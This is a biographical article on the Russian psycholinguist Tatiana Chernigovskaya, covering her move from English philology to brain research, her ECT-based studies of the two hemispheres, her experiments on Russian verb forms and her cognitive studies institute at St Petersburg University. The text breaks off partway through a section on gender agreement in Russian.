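# Tatiana Chernigovskaya's career in linguistics, brain research and public lecturing

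## How did a student of English philology become a brain researcher?

Tatiana Vladimirovna Chernigovskaya (born 7 February 1947 in Leningrad, now St Petersburg) is a Russian researcher of language and the brain. She works in psycholinguistics (the experimental study of how people produce, understand and learn language) and neurolinguistics (the study of how the brain supports language). She heads the Institute for Cognitive Studies at St Petersburg University and belongs to the Russian Academy of Education, according to the introduction to her interview with the Russian news agency RIA Novosti (2024).

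Most Russians know Chernigovskaya from television. In a review of her book *The Cheshire Smile of Schrödinger's Cat*, the psychologists Sergienko and Alexandrov (2015) remarked that readers would probably hear her voice as they read, because they knew it so well from popular programmes about the brain and consciousness. She still writes for the public as well as for colleagues. In August 2026 the Russian science newspaper *Troitsky Variant – Nauka* reviewed a large book that she wrote with the neurophysiologist Konstantin Anokhin. The review, *What is my mind?* (2026), recommended the book to neuroscientists, philosophers and other educated people, but warned that not everyone would find it easy.

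Her first degree, however, was in English.

### From the philology faculty to the Sechenov Institute

Chernigovskaya studied in the English department of the philological faculty at Leningrad State University, now St Petersburg State University. Philology in the Russian sense covers both languages and their literatures. She chose experimental phonetics, the study of speech sounds through measurement and listening tests, and this choice explains most of her later path to brain research. The CV published with her filmed talk *Biosemiotics, Neurosemiotics and Language acquisition* on Canal-U, a French academic video site, gives 1970 as her graduation year and lists extra university courses in psychology, sensory physiology, sensory psychology, brain sciences and neurolinguistics. If the list is right, she had begun to move away from philology before she graduated.

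Leningrad was a good city for such a student. The university's phonetics department had its own tradition of acoustic and perceptual research, and *From the history of Russian phonetics* (Svetozarova, 2020) covers its history from the 1950s to the 1970s. Physiologists in the city were already working on speech, so a phonetician who wanted to work among them did not have to persuade anyone that it was a proper subject. At the Pavlov Institute of Physiology, Ludmila Chistovich led a group on the auditory perception of speech from 1961 to 1985, for the first twenty years jointly with her husband, Valery Kozhevnikov. Foreign colleagues knew the group as the "Leningrad school", according to *From classical psychoacoustics to the psychoacoustics of speech* (Lyublinskaya and Ogorodnikova, 2010).

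Chernigovskaya went to a different institute, the Sechenov Institute of Evolutionary Physiology and Biochemistry. She had worked there since 1972, according to *Chernigovskaya Tatiana*, her university's English page about her. Neither that page nor the curriculum vitae covers the two years after her graduation.

Evolutionary physiology is the study of how the functions of living bodies evolved, such as how hearing or the regulation of salt and water changed from one kind of animal to another. Researchers compare species, follow the development of individuals, and observe how functions break down in illness. Chernigovskaya later wrote a history of the field with the physiologist Yuri Natochin, published in 1997. An essay in her 2013 book extends the approach well beyond physiology. It compares the salt and water balance of animals, human language and computer programming languages, and finds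 the same tendencies in all three, such as growing differentiation and the appearance of distinct functional units. Sergienko and Alexandrov admired the essay but noted that the programming languages prove little, because their designers carry over principles of their own.

Language fits this programme more easily than the programme's name suggests. Humans have speech and their relatives don't, so an evolutionary physiologist can ask which older abilities it grew from. The institute's staff still study this question. In *Evolution of the central mechanisms of oral speech*, Stankova, Kruchinina and colleagues (2020) start from communication among social animals and consider how voluntary control of the voice could have arisen.

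Chernigovskaya worked in three of the institute's laboratories, which St Petersburg University's Russian biography of her names without dates:

- bioacoustics, the study of how animals and people produce and perceive sound;
- functional asymmetry of the human brain, meaning the division of mental work between its left and right halves, or hemispheres;
- comparative physiology of sensory systems, which sets the senses of different species side by side.

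She rose to the rank of leading researcher. Her publications suggest that she studied hearing before she studied the brain's two hemispheres. Her papers from the 1970s are about the perception of sound, and those on the hemispheres, written with the researchers Lev Balonov and Vadim Deglin, appeared in 1983 and 1986.

Chernigovskaya describes the move briefly in the introduction to her book *The Cheshire Smile of Schrödinger's Cat*. She writes that she made her way "along the roads of different sciences", beginning with linguistics and sensory physiology and gradually moving into neuroscience, psychology, artificial intelligence, semiotics (the study of signs) and philosophy. Her starting with both linguistics and physiology agrees with the list of student courses and makes the change of field look less abrupt. She doesn't explain there why she made the move or mention a teacher by name.

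Decades later, she argued that linguistics and brain research belong together. She told a panel on university education that people who claim to know everything about the brain must also know about phonemes, the smallest distinctive sounds, and morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words (St Petersburg University, *Separating sciences by branch should be left in the 20th century*, 2021). But a remark about curricula in 2021 is weak evidence of what she thought when she graduated in 1970.

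### The loudness of syllables

Her first dissertation, defended in 1977, was titled "Features of human perception of low-frequency amplitude modulation of sound and the amplitude-modulation characteristics of speech". It was about how people perceive slow changes in the loudness of sound, and how loudness varies in speech.

When someone says "banana", the voice is loud on each of the three vowels and drops at the *b* and at each *n*. A graph of loudness over time, which acousticians call the envelope, therefore has three humps, one for each syllable. A person who speaks four syllables a second produces about four humps a second. This is the slow rise and fall in the title. "Low-frequency" refers to the pace of the humps, not to a deep voice. The same speaker's vocal folds vibrate a hundred times a second or more.

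To study how people hear such changes, an experimenter strips away the words and keeps only the swelling. The usual stimulus is a pure tone whose strength goes up and down regularly:

s(t) = A · [1 + m · cos(2πFt)] · sin(2πft)

Here *f* is the frequency of the tone, which the listener hears as pitch, and *A* is its average strength. *F* is the number of swells per second, and *m* is their depth, from 0 for a perfectly steady tone to 1 for a tone that fades to nothing in every trough. At *m* = 0.5 the strength moves between half of *A* and one and a half times *A*, a difference of about 9.5 decibels, which anyone with normal hearing notices when the swells are slow. The experimenter then reduces *m* until the listener can no longer tell the swelling tone from a steady one, and that value is the threshold for that *F*. Thresholds for a range of *F* values give a curve of the ear's sensitivity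 to slow and fast changes.

The second half of the title concerns speech. The researcher measures how fast and how deeply the envelope of real speech rises and falls. Comparing the two sets of measurements can show whether the ear is most sensitive at the rates at which speech varies most. Chernigovskaya and Morozov (1974) published this comparison three years before the defence, in *Link between thresholds of human hearing and amplitude-modulated sound*, a three-page paper in *Biophysics*.

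Another Soviet researcher, S. M. Ishchenko, tested how well listeners judge the pace of such tones. In the experiment, reported in *Human auditory estimation of the modulation frequency of an amplitude-modulated tone*, people heard a tone of 1,000 hertz and estimated how fast it swelled. As the true pace rose from 1 to 10 swells a second, the average error grew from 0.1 to 0.4, or about 4% of the true pace at 10. The error reached 6.2 at 20 swells a second, almost a third of the true pace, and 21.8 at 60. Judging a pace is a different task from detecting that a tone swells at all, so these results can't be used in place of Chernigovskaya's thresholds, but they do show that listeners were most accurate in the range where syllables fall.

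Her 2013 book returned to the subject. According to Sergienko and Alexandrov, it presents human hearing as selectively sensitive to the modulations of speech, based on evidence from Russian, English, Swedish and German speakers. A match between hearing and Russian alone might be a peculiarity of Russian, so the other languages strengthen the evidence, though four related European languages are still a narrow sample of the world's several thousand. Even a close match doesn't show whether human hearing became tuned to speech or people came to speak at a pace that an older kind of ear already handled well. Comparison with other animals bears on that question, which is one reason to study it in an institute of evolutionary physiology.

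In *Dependence of the perception of low-frequency amplitude modulation on age and training* (1977), first published in Russian in 1976, Chernigovskaya examined whether this sensitivity changes within a lifetime. An effect of training would mean that people can learn to hear slow changes better, while an effect of age would suggest that the ability grows or declines over time. Age and practice are hard to separate, though, in people who have been listening to speech all their lives.

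This work used listening tests, which she had learned as a phonetician, and required no surgery or nerve recordings. Physiologists counted the method as theirs too. *Trends in the development of the physiology of hearing*, by Altman, Vaitulevich and colleagues from the Pavlov and Sechenov institutes, puts psychoacoustics first among the divisions of hearing physiology while also calling it a part of experimental psychology. The half of the thesis that dealt with speech required choosing suitable speakers and deciding where one syllable stopped and the next began. A phonetician was arguably better prepared for that than a biology graduate. She still had to learn to ask what the ear and brain do with the signal, as a physiologist would, and her extra courses had given her a start on this.

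The university's biography does not name a supervisor. V. P. Morozov, her co-author on two papers from 1974, is the obvious candidate, but co-authorship is weak evidence that he supervised her.

### One dissertation, two specialties

Chernigovskaya became a Candidate of Sciences with her 1977 thesis. This is the first Soviet and Russian research degree, roughly equivalent to a PhD, and her English-language curriculum vitae translates it that way. The higher degree, Doctor of Sciences, has no close counterpart in Britain or the United States. It requires a second, larger dissertation, usually after many more years of research, and plenty of Russian scholars never take it. Chernigovskaya received hers sixteen years after the first degree.

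In this system, each dissertation belongs to a specialty from an official list of research fields, while the degree is named after a broader branch of learning, such as biological or philological sciences. Her candidate thesis was in the specialty of physiology, so on paper the English philologist had become a physiologist, with no research degree in linguistics.

Chernigovskaya returned to linguistics in her 1993 doctoral dissertation, which she defended in two specialties, theory of linguistics and physiology. Its title translates as "The evolution of language and cognitive functions: physiological and neurolinguistic aspects". These details appear in the university's Russian biography of her, and a file the university compiled on her in 2019 has the same wording.

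Other pages credit her with two doctorates. Kazan Federal University's *Tatyana Chernigovskaya* calls her "Doctor of Biological Sciences, Doctor of Philology". Canal-U's speaker profile, *Tatiana Chernigovskaya*, says she holds "doctoral degrees in Human Physiology and Linguistics" from the Sechenov Institute. *Tatyana Chernigovskaya*, from the publisher Iztok-Zapad, gives her a PhD in biological and philological sciences, which also confuses the two levels of degree.

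The evidence favours a single doctorate. None of the pages that credit her with two doctorates gives a second dissertation or a second date. The 2019 university file, which describes the dissertation in full, lists her only as a doctor of biological sciences, and the university's English page has "Doctor of Science in Human Physiology". This evidence comes from her employer, but an author's note beside Chernigovskaya (2005), a short article in the psychology journal of Moscow's Higher School of Economics, also mentions one doctoral dissertation and the same two specialties. The note is not fully independent, since it very likely rests on what she told the editors, but it is hard to believe that she would have left out a second doctorate.

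The confusion probably comes from the curriculum vitae on Canal-U, where the single line for 1993 reads "Doctor of Science in Linguistics and in Human Physiology". In the Russian system, this means one degree across two fields, but a reader who does not know that system could easily count two degrees, as the description on the same page does. The sources are all biographies rather than degree certificates, so the formal wording of the award remains slightly uncertain. However, none of them gives evidence of a second dissertation. Chernigovskaya has one doctorate, in biological sciences, for work that she also defended as linguistics.

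In 1995, Chernigovskaya became a professor of both general linguistics and medicine at St Petersburg State University. According to the university's Russian biography, she also kept her post at the Sechenov Institute until 1998.

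## What did her experiments on language and the brain find?

Chernigovskaya's experiments on language fall into two periods. In the 1980s, at the Sechenov Institute, she tested psychiatric patients in the minutes after a seizure had largely suppressed activity in one half of the brain. From about 2000 she studied how people form Russian verbs, first in children and language learners and later using a brain scanner. The early findings are bolder than the later ones but rest on weaker evidence.

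### Testing one hemisphere at a time

Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) is a psychiatric treatment in which an electric current through the head triggers an epileptic seizure. In unilateral ECT, both electrodes are placed on the same side of the head. Balonov and Deglin, psychiatrists at a Leningrad hospital, noticed that after unilateral ECT their patients temporarily behaved like people with damage to that side of the brain. They turned this observation into a research method and published a book about it in 1976. *Electroconvulsive Therapy and the Lateralization of Linguistic Functions*, by the linguist Pettersson (1983), examines that book at length and reconstructs the procedure.

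The patients took no psychiatric drugs from the day before treatment and had no anaesthetic. The doctors placed two small metal electrodes 10 to 12 centimetres apart on one side of the skull and applied about 165 volts for roughly three-quarters of a second, adjusting the dose to keep the seizure in one hemisphere. About five minutes later, scalp recordings showed a nearly normal rhythm on the untreated side and the slow, high waves of deep coma on the other. By then the patient could respond. The researchers had about 15 minutes for testing after a right-sided seizure and about 25 after a left-sided one. A course consisted of eight to twelve treatments, two days apart, which allowed repeated tests.

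Suppose a patient can name a spoon while the right hemisphere is out of action but not while the left one is. This suggests that the left hemisphere can manage naming without much help and that the right one cannot. The comparison is within one person, so differences in schooling or intelligence between patients don't affect it. Hearing loss is also an unlikely explanation, because in a test of ten patients, one-sided seizures caused only brief and sporadic changes in hearing, while seizures on both sides made faint tones harder to hear.

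After left-sided treatment, patients lost speech altogether, then recovered single words with great effort. After right-sided treatment, they soon talked more than usual, in a flat or nasal voice. One patient in this state, asked to identify a spoon, explained at some length that it was a little spoon for stirring tea.

To judge how completely the seizure had switched off the treated hemisphere, Balonov and Deglin relied on scalp recordings, which mainly register the surface of the brain. Pettersson pointed out that moving the electrodes changed the patients' symptoms, which should not have happened if the whole hemisphere had been inactive. It is safer to say that the seizure severely weakened the hemisphere than that it switched it off. The seizure also left the patient confused. When the doctors placed one electrode nearer the front, a 38-year-old engineer told them that he was 23, then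 25, then 33, and gave his correct age only after 35 minutes. After ten right-sided treatments, half of the patients had symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language that usually follows damage to the left hemisphere. A language error after a right-sided seizure could therefore come from the accumulated treatments as well as from the latest one.

All 150 patients in the book had depression or schizophrenia, and 119 were women. Pettersson thought mental illness was unlikely to move language to another part of the brain, and he largely accepted the results as reliable. He was much harsher about the ethics. A patient without anaesthetic could experience pain and panic if the current failed to set off a seizure, and Pettersson considered it "more than likely" that the experiments had caused much unnecessary suffering. Soviet psychiatrists did regard one-sided seizures as treatment, but their Western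 colleagues tried to produce a seizure of the whole brain because they believed that only this relieved depression.

Later practice makes the comparison even harder to defend. Dragovic, Allet and Janca (2004) write in *Electroconvulsive therapy and determination of cerebral dominance* that doctors place the electrodes over the hemisphere that does not control speech, usually the right, to spare memory and language, whereas the Leningrad method needed seizures on both sides.

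Pettersson was writing about the 1976 book, not Chernigovskaya's papers. But his objections also apply to Chernigovskaya's results, because she worked in Balonov's group with the same two psychiatrists and the same kind of treatment.

### A patient with two languages

The group's most surprising case was a patient who had learned one language at home and another at school. In her article *"Noise" as a key to semiosis* (2022), Chernigovskaya recalls that the patient preferred one language or the other depending on which hemisphere was active. She first presented the case in Tartu, Estonia, at the interdisciplinary seminars of Yuri Lotman, a scholar of literature and culture.

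Chernigovskaya, Balonov and Deglin (1983), in *Bilingualism and brain functional asymmetry*, explained the preference with a distinction from the grammatical theory of the time. "The dog chased the cat" and "It was the cat that the dog chased" differ in surface structure, the words and their order, but share a deep structure, the underlying relation between a chaser and a chased. The researchers assigned the deep structures of the native language to the right hemisphere, and the deep structures of the school language and the surface structures of both languages to the left. They suggested that the way a person learns a language affects where the brain handles it.

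One patient can show that such an arrangement is possible, but not that it is common. The case also doesn't show that the method of learning mattered, because the patient learned the school language later in life too. Kotik-Friedgut (2006), in *Development of the Lurian Approach*, stresses that age and manner of learning usually go together, and that determining whether two languages share brain areas also requires knowing how well the person speaks them and what the test demands.

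Some of her own evidence nevertheless supports the suggestion. She played words to both ears of healthy bilinguals and measured the advantage of the right ear, which sends its strongest signals to the left hemisphere. Russians who had learned Estonian through conversation showed similar effects in both languages. Estonians who had learned Russian mainly from books showed a larger right-ear advantage in Russian, roughly as one would expect from the 1983 paper. Evidence from brain damage suggests that the two languages share more of the brain, at least in people who grow up with both. Kotik-Friedgut cites a study of Georgian–Russian bilinguals with aphasia in which no more than 2% had clearly different problems in their two languages.

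In *Lateralization of Languages in Bilinguals* (1992), Chernigovskaya described the experimental findings as "very mixed" and noted that researchers often interpreted them in almost incompatible ways.

### Words, things and other words

Three years after the bilingual case, Chernigovskaya and Deglin (1986), in *Brain functional asymmetry and neural organization of linguistic competence*, proposed a general division of labour in which the right hemisphere connects a sign with the thing it stands for and the left connects signs with one another. The right would link the word "dog" with the animal, and the left would link "dog" with "puppy", the plural "dogs", and a verb that agrees with it. On this account, speech begins in the right hemisphere with something to say about the world, and the left hemisphere gives it grammatical form.

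In the Russian sentence *Koshku uvidela sobaka* ("The dog saw the cat"), for example, the cat comes first, but the ending *-u* marks it as the one seen. Chernigovskaya and Deglin assigned the handling of such endings to the left hemisphere. The word order presents the cat as already under discussion and the dog as new information, and they assigned this kind of syntax to the right hemisphere. They also suggested that the right hemisphere's abilities are the most universal, while the left probably deals with what is peculiar to each national language.

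Tests on Russian psychiatric patients fall well short of supporting that last step, since a claim about universal abilities needs evidence from speakers of many languages. Results from healthy people soon complicated the more limited claim about news and word order. Chernigovskaya and Vartanian (1991) played recorded Russian phrases to one ear of right-handed adults, with noise in the other ear, and timed their choice among printed answers. Emotional intonation gave the expected advantage to the left ear, and so to the right hemisphere. But when stress marked the important part of a sentence, most listeners did better with the right ear. Familiar, idiom-like phrases favoured the right hemisphere and complex ones the left. Either hemisphere could therefore play the larger part in processing the same kind of information, depending on how much analysis the phrase required.

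### Does the herring live in trees?

In a syllogism, a conclusion follows from two premises: if all A are B, and x is an A, then x is B. This reasoning is valid whatever the letters stand for, so a person can reason correctly from a plainly false premise. Such a premise can separate two ways of thinking, as in this invented example: all fish live in trees, and the herring is a fish. Does the herring live in trees?

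Someone reasoning only from the premises must answer yes, while someone relying on experience will object that herring live in the sea and may refuse to go on. In Deglin and Kinsbourne's experiments, described in *Divergent Thinking Styles of the Hemispheres* (1996), patients usually reasoned from the premises when their right hemisphere was suppressed, even when they knew the facts and the conclusion was absurd. With the left suppressed, the same patients relied on what they already knew and refused to answer if the content was false or unfamiliar.

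The 1996 study tested an idea that the Leningrad group had already explored. A Russian paper, *Solution of syllogisms during transient depression of the right or left hemisphere*, appeared in the journal *Fiziologiia cheloveka* ("Human Physiology") in 1990. Its entry in St Petersburg University's research database names no authors, but they were probably Chernigovskaya and Deglin, since the database lists work by the university's researchers and the two had published together on syllogistic thinking in 1986. The 1996 study isn't a fully independent check because Deglin was one of its authors, though Chernigovskaya was not, and it used the same method.

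The refusals are harder to interpret than the absurd conclusions. A patient whose left hemisphere has just had a seizure has trouble with language, and may refuse to answer a strange question partly because it is hard to follow. Correct answers to easy questions with true premises can't rule this out, because a patient can give them from general knowledge and ignore the premises.

People with healthy brains also refuse such questions. In the early 1930s the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria gave logic problems to illiterate farmers in Uzbekistan. As Kotik-Friedgut recounts, they could not solve problems that went beyond their own experience, and one explained, "We never speak about the things we did not see." Luria attributed the difference to schooling. His finding doesn't refute the ECT result, in which the same people gave both kinds of answer, but it casts doubt on whether reasoning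 from experience belongs to the right hemisphere as such. Perhaps a seizure on the left disrupts a skill people learn at school, and they return to an older habit of reasoning from experience.

Deglin and Kinsbourne concluded that both hemispheres contribute in an intact brain, in proportions that depend on the problem. Chernigovskaya has moved toward the same view. Her 2022 article lists many functions that the group had once assigned to each hemisphere, with syllogisms and late-learned languages on the left and metaphor and humour on the right. She calls such lists mere schemes, regrets that researchers tend to discard cases that don't fit, and writes that our cognitive skills no longer divide in two. The left hemisphere's leading role in the speech of most right-handed people has held up well enough for psychiatrists to plan treatment around it, but the broader division into two kinds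 of mind has not held up.

### One system for verbs, or two?

The verb experiments concern the mental lexicon, the store of words and word forms in a speaker's mind. English speakers must have memorised "sang", but they can't have memorised "blicked", which they will say without hesitation when they meet the new verb "to blick". On the dual-system view, associated above all with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the mind therefore has a rule that adds *-ed* and a separate memory for exceptions. Supporters of a single system reply that one associative memory can produce both kinds of form, and that it produces "blicked" because "blick" resembles many familiar verbs.

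If people retrieve irregular forms from memory, common ones should come more easily than rare ones. A rule should work equally well for common and rare regular verbs on the dual-system view, while frequency should matter for both regular and irregular verbs on the single-system view.

English is poorly suited to settling the question because its regular and irregular verbs differ in several ways at once. The regular pattern is the most common, speakers apply it to new verbs, and only it forms the past tense by adding a separate ending to a stem. An experimenter who finds a difference between "walked" and "sang" can't easily tell which of these properties caused it. Brain imaging has not removed the difficulty. *Origins of Dissociations in the English Past Tense*, a 2021 paper on conflicting results, describes one study in which Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe important for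 language, was more active for regular verbs, and another in which it was equally active for both kinds.

Russian separates some of these properties. The infinitives *delat'* ("to do") and *pisat'* ("to write") look alike, but "they do" is *delajut* and "they write" is *pishut*. The stem of the first verb is *delaj-*, which loses its *j* before the consonant of the infinitive ending but keeps it before a vowel, as in *delaj-ut*. The stem of the second is *pisa-*, which loses its *a* before a vowel, changes *s* to *sh* and shifts the stress. Both forms consist of a stem and an ending, so a form can have separate parts whether or not it is regular. Speakers can't tell from an unfamiliar infinitive in *-at'* which pattern to follow, so someone who didn't know *pisat'* could reasonably guess the incorrect form *pisajut*.

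Russian has eleven verb classes by the usual count, and several of them accept new verbs. Regularity is therefore a matter of degree, and anyone who explains Russian verbs with one rule and a list of exceptions has to decide how regular a verb must be for the rule to apply.

### American students and Russian children

Chernigovskaya worked on this problem with Kira Gor of the University of Maryland. In *Generation of Complex Verbal Morphology in First and Second Language Acquisition* (Gor and Chernigovskaya, 2003), they gave the same test to 20 American students at the end of their second semester of Russian and to 20 children at a St Petersburg kindergarten. Five of the children were aged four, nine were aged five and six were aged six.

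The test used 60 verbs from four classes. Two were the classes of *delat'* and *pisat'*, and the other two, which include *nosit'* ("to carry") and *probovat'* ("to try"), have infinitives that do reveal the pattern. Each class had five common verbs, five rare ones and five invented ones, which differed from real verbs only at the beginning. The experimenter said what some people did yesterday and asked what they were doing today, so the participant had to produce the present tense. A week later, everyone repeated the test starting from infinitives.

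The invented verbs are the most informative because nobody could have memorised their forms. The table shows the percentage of answers that followed each pattern.

| Group | *Delat'* pattern for verbs modelled on the *delat'* class | *Delat'* pattern for verbs modelled on the *pisat'* class | *Pisat'* pattern for verbs modelled on the *pisat'* class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 4 | 74 | 68 | 4 |
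| Children aged 5 | 59 | 39 | 14 |
| Children aged 6 | 50 | 30 | 28 |
| American students | 71 | 65 | 27.5 |

The four-year-olds applied the *delat'* pattern to nearly everything, as if it were a general rule. The six-year-olds distinguished the two kinds of invented verb, although the only clue was their resemblance to real verbs. They seem to have drawn analogies with verbs they remembered, which fits the single-system view. The Americans barely distinguished the two kinds, probably because they didn't know most of the real verbs.

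With the two more transparent verb classes, the students were better than the children at finding the stem. But they often then attached the wrong type of ending or forgot to change a consonant, mistakes the six-year-olds made far less often. Gor and Chernigovskaya concluded that children learn a conjugation as a whole pattern, by association, while adults in a classroom learn separate rules and apply them unevenly. This explanation is plausible because the students had heard little Russian but had been taught a lot of explicit grammar. It also means the answer to the dispute may depend on which learners are tested.

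The samples were small, with each percentage for the four-year-olds based on five children and about 50 answers. Past-tense prompts produced more *delat'* answers and infinitive prompts more *pisat'* answers, particularly among the Americans, even though both forms contain the same information about the stem. Gor and Chernigovskaya suspected that people were matching the number of syllables, or that past-tense forms took more effort. Practice may also have contributed, since the infinitives always came second.

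### Aphasia and the scanner

Studying brain damage is another way to look for two systems, because if rules and memory depend on different parts of the brain, an injury should sometimes impair one and spare the other. *The mental lexicon in the breakdown of the language system in patients with aphasia*, published in the linguistics journal *Voprosy Jazykoznanija* in 2009, reported an experiment on this using tests designed for Russian verbs. It concluded that hypotheses about a universal organisation of the mental lexicon were premature and that researchers needed to compare languages. The journal's online record of the article lists no authors, but the references include five works by Chernigovskaya and Gor on the same subject, so she was probably involved.

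Chernigovskaya was the fourth of five authors on the imaging study, *Changes in functional connectivity within the fronto-temporal brain network* (Kireev, Slioussar et al., 2015). The team scanned 21 healthy Russian speakers aged 19 to 32. An infinitive appeared on a screen for 0.7 seconds, and the participant said the "I" form aloud as fast as possible. The "regular" verbs all belonged to the *delat'* class, and the "irregular" ones to several small classes that no longer take in new verbs. The test also included invented verbs and nouns.

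Participants made mistakes on 3.0% of the regular verbs and 13.1% of the irregular ones. This difference affects how the brain results can be interpreted, because a harder task makes the brain work harder whatever system it uses. An earlier analysis of the same experiment had found that activity in the left frontal language region rose along with the error rate, from regular to irregular to invented verbs. That pattern suggested that the activity reflected effort, and gave no reason to assume two mechanisms.

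In 2015 the team looked instead at how closely activity in one brain region follows activity in another. The left frontal region was more closely coupled with the upper part of the temporal lobe, on both sides of the brain, for regular verbs than for irregular ones. In people who made many mistakes, irregular verbs were associated with a stronger link between the frontal region and an area involved in resolving conflicts, which reflected effort. An earlier study of English speakers had found a similar frontal–temporal effect in a listening task, so the effect is unlikely to be specific to Russian or to speaking aloud. However, the team found it for only one of the three frontal spots they examined, and coupling of this kind doesn't show which region influences which.

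The verb studies count fairly strongly against the simplest dual-system view, of one rule plus a list of exceptions, but they don't show that the single-system view is right. The *delat'* pattern does behave like a default, and frequency alone can't easily explain the stronger coupling for regular verbs, because regular verbs were equally dominant in the English study and the two sets of results still partly differed. Kireev and colleagues raised the possibility that a hybrid, with several rules of different standing, fits best. The general dispute has continued, and *Neural Dynamics of Processing Inflectional Morphology*, a 2024 study of Korean verbs, cites imaging evidence both for storing whole words and for breaking them into parts.

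The scanner experiment also compared only the two extremes of the Russian verb system. Kireev and colleagues left large classes such as those of *nosit'* and *probovat'* for later work. These classes accept new verbs but are not the default, so they would better test whether the brain has one rule, several, or none.

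## What did she build at St Petersburg University?

Chernigovskaya had published as a physiologist for two decades when she became a professor at St Petersburg State University in 1995. She worked in the Department of General Linguistics and taught psycholinguistics and neurolinguistics. In 1998, according to the university, she received a Russian state scholarship for outstanding scientists, which ran until 2001, and a Fulbright grant for academic exchange with the United States.

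### Degrees in a field without a name

In 2000 the department opened a specialisation in psycholinguistics on her initiative. It was a track within an existing degree, so the students still graduated as linguists. Separate master's programmes in psycholinguistics and in cognitive studies came later. St Petersburg University's *Tatiana Chernigovskaya is the winner of the Academician Likhachev Star Medal* credits her with starting both and calls them the first in Russia. That may well be true, but the university doesn't give the opening dates needed to compare them with programmes elsewhere.

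The cognitive studies programme was still running in September 2023, when staff discussed that year's admissions. The university's minutes of the meeting record 30 applicants for four doctoral places and a request for six places the following year. Chernigovskaya expects these students to do experiments. In RIA Novosti's interview *Man may stop being the "king of nature"* (2024), she said that nobody at her institute could defend academic work that was "just a philosophical talk".

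At the 2021 panel on university education, Chernigovskaya acknowledged a practical problem with teaching across disciplines. State standards fix the number of hours in a curriculum, so a linguistics course that adds brain science has to drop something else. According to St Petersburg University, she told the panel that universities needed some method of choosing what to include, but she didn't propose one.

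The official list of specialties for research degrees did not include cognitive science until 2021, when the education ministry added it along with 20 other new fields, according to HSE University's *All of the Most Interesting Research Today Happens at the Borders*. Her doctoral students therefore had to qualify in other fields. Of the 13 dissertations in St Petersburg University's Russian biography of her, ten are in linguistics specialties and two are in physiology. The other earned a PhD from Utrecht University in the Netherlands.

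### Laboratory, department and institute

By 2019 Chernigovskaya headed two units at the university, the Laboratory for Cognitive Studies and the Department of the Problems of Convergence in Natural Sciences and Humanities. "Convergence" here means that previously separate fields begin to share questions and methods. The abbreviation NBICS is often used in Russian science policy, and the university explains it as the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology, and the cognitive and social sciences.

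St Petersburg University's research database credits the department with a philosophical article on rationality and relativism, a study of how the brain detects errors when people lie (whether sober or after drinking alcohol), and a chapter by Gor and Chernigovskaya on how formal teaching affects the learning of verb forms. These publications give an idea of the department's range, but the brain-scanning study of Russian verbs is a better example of disciplines converging, because a linguistic question about verb classes determined what the physiologists measured.

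Chernigovskaya's argument for convergence is mostly practical. She told the 2021 panel that engineers working on speech recognition need linguistics, and so do speech therapists, whose mistakes can harm patients. At a conference on the physiologist Alexei Ukhtomsky, covered in St Petersburg University's *We have entered a new phase in science development* (2025), she compared traditional science to a basket of separate bags and boxes and said that its time had largely passed. But she also warned that returning to something like the old natural philosophy carried risks, and that each field had to keep its integrity.

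The university's biographies of Chernigovskaya don't give founding dates for the laboratory or the department, or the dates of her appointment to either. The university's database credits the department with papers from 2008 and 2009, but this is weak evidence that the department existed then, because universities often credit a unit with its members' older papers.

St Petersburg University still introduced her as head of the laboratory and the department in July 2019, but by 22 June 2021 it was calling her head of the Institute for Cognitive Studies, so she most likely took up that post between those dates. She was probably also the institute's first director, since the university referred readers to an interview with her about creating it when announcing her Likhachev award.

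The institute seems to have replaced the laboratory. St Petersburg University's 2019 file on her describes her as head of the department and the laboratory, while the later Russian biography repeats most of the wording but replaces "laboratory" with the institute. The institute appears to be fairly small, since ten researchers and teachers besides Chernigovskaya attended the 2023 meeting.

### Reading, ambiguity and pronouns

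Much of the group's research is about how a reader works out a sentence in a fraction of a second. One of its main tools is eye tracking. A reader's eyes jump from point to point along a line of text, resting for about a quarter of a second each time. They rest longer on difficult words and often jump back when a sentence turns out to mean something unexpected, so a camera that records these movements can show where the reader had trouble. The institute can record the brain's electrical activity at the same time.

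In the invented sentence "The journalist photographed the daughter of the actress who was standing on the balcony," either the daughter or the actress could have been on the balcony. In Russian the word for "who" has a gender, so its ending shows at once which of them is meant if "daughter" is replaced with "son". Experimenters can therefore compare an ambiguous sentence with an almost identical clear one, which is much harder in English.

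Pronouns raise a related problem. In "Masha hugged Olga, and Katya kissed her", most people take "her" to be Olga, perhaps because both words are objects of their verbs. In a 2017 paper listed by the university, Chernigovskaya and Veronika Prokopenya used Russian data to choose between explanations of this preference for parallel roles. Chernigovskaya had also studied how Russian speakers with aphasia interpret pronouns.

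"Experimental studies of grammar", a series of three articles in the linguistics journal *Voprosy Jazykoznanija*, brought this research together. The 2016 article was on ambiguous sentences, the 2017 one on expressions with both a literal and a non-literal meaning, and the 2018 one on how listeners and readers interpret pronouns. Chernigovskaya was the last of five authors on the first and third articles. The other four, Daria Chernova, Natalia Slioussar, Tatiana Petrova and Prokopenya, had written or were completing dissertations under her supervision.

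Her students' dissertations also show how her interests changed. Four of the first five, defended between 1996 and 2003, were about the brain's two hemispheres, and none of the later ones has the hemispheres in its title. The three most recent on the university's list, from 2016 to 2018, are about ambiguous sentences, pronouns and how readers recognize words. Svetlana Alekseeva, who wrote the last of these, was a senior researcher at the institute by 2023.

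The university also says that Chernigovskaya runs joint doctoral training with the Netherlands, Norway and the United States. Two of her students, including Slioussar, earned doctorates at Utrecht, which confirms the Dutch part.

Slioussar later led a study, without Chernigovskaya, that shows what Russian can add to this kind of research. *Gender Agreement Attraction in Russian* (Slioussar and Malko, 2016) examines a slip that English speakers also make. In "The key to the cabinets were rusty", the verb should agree with "key" but agrees with the nearer noun, "cabinets". Earlier research had found that people make this mistake when the main noun is singular and the nearer one plural, but hardly ever the other way round. The usual explanation was that plural nouns are especially distracting, but singular main nouns may instead be especially easy to override. Experiments on number can't separate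 the two explanations, because a noun that differs in number from a singular one is always plural.

Russian has three genders, and past-tense verbs agree with the gender of the noun, so "was" is *byl* with a masculine noun, *byla* with a feminine one and *bylo* with a neuter one. A feminine main noun can therefore appear with either a masculine or a neuter distractor. Slioussar and Malko ran one experiment on speaking and three on comprehension. The speaking experiment was modelled on a Slovak study in which people completed sentences from their opening words. In comprehension, the slip is failing to notice a wrong ending.

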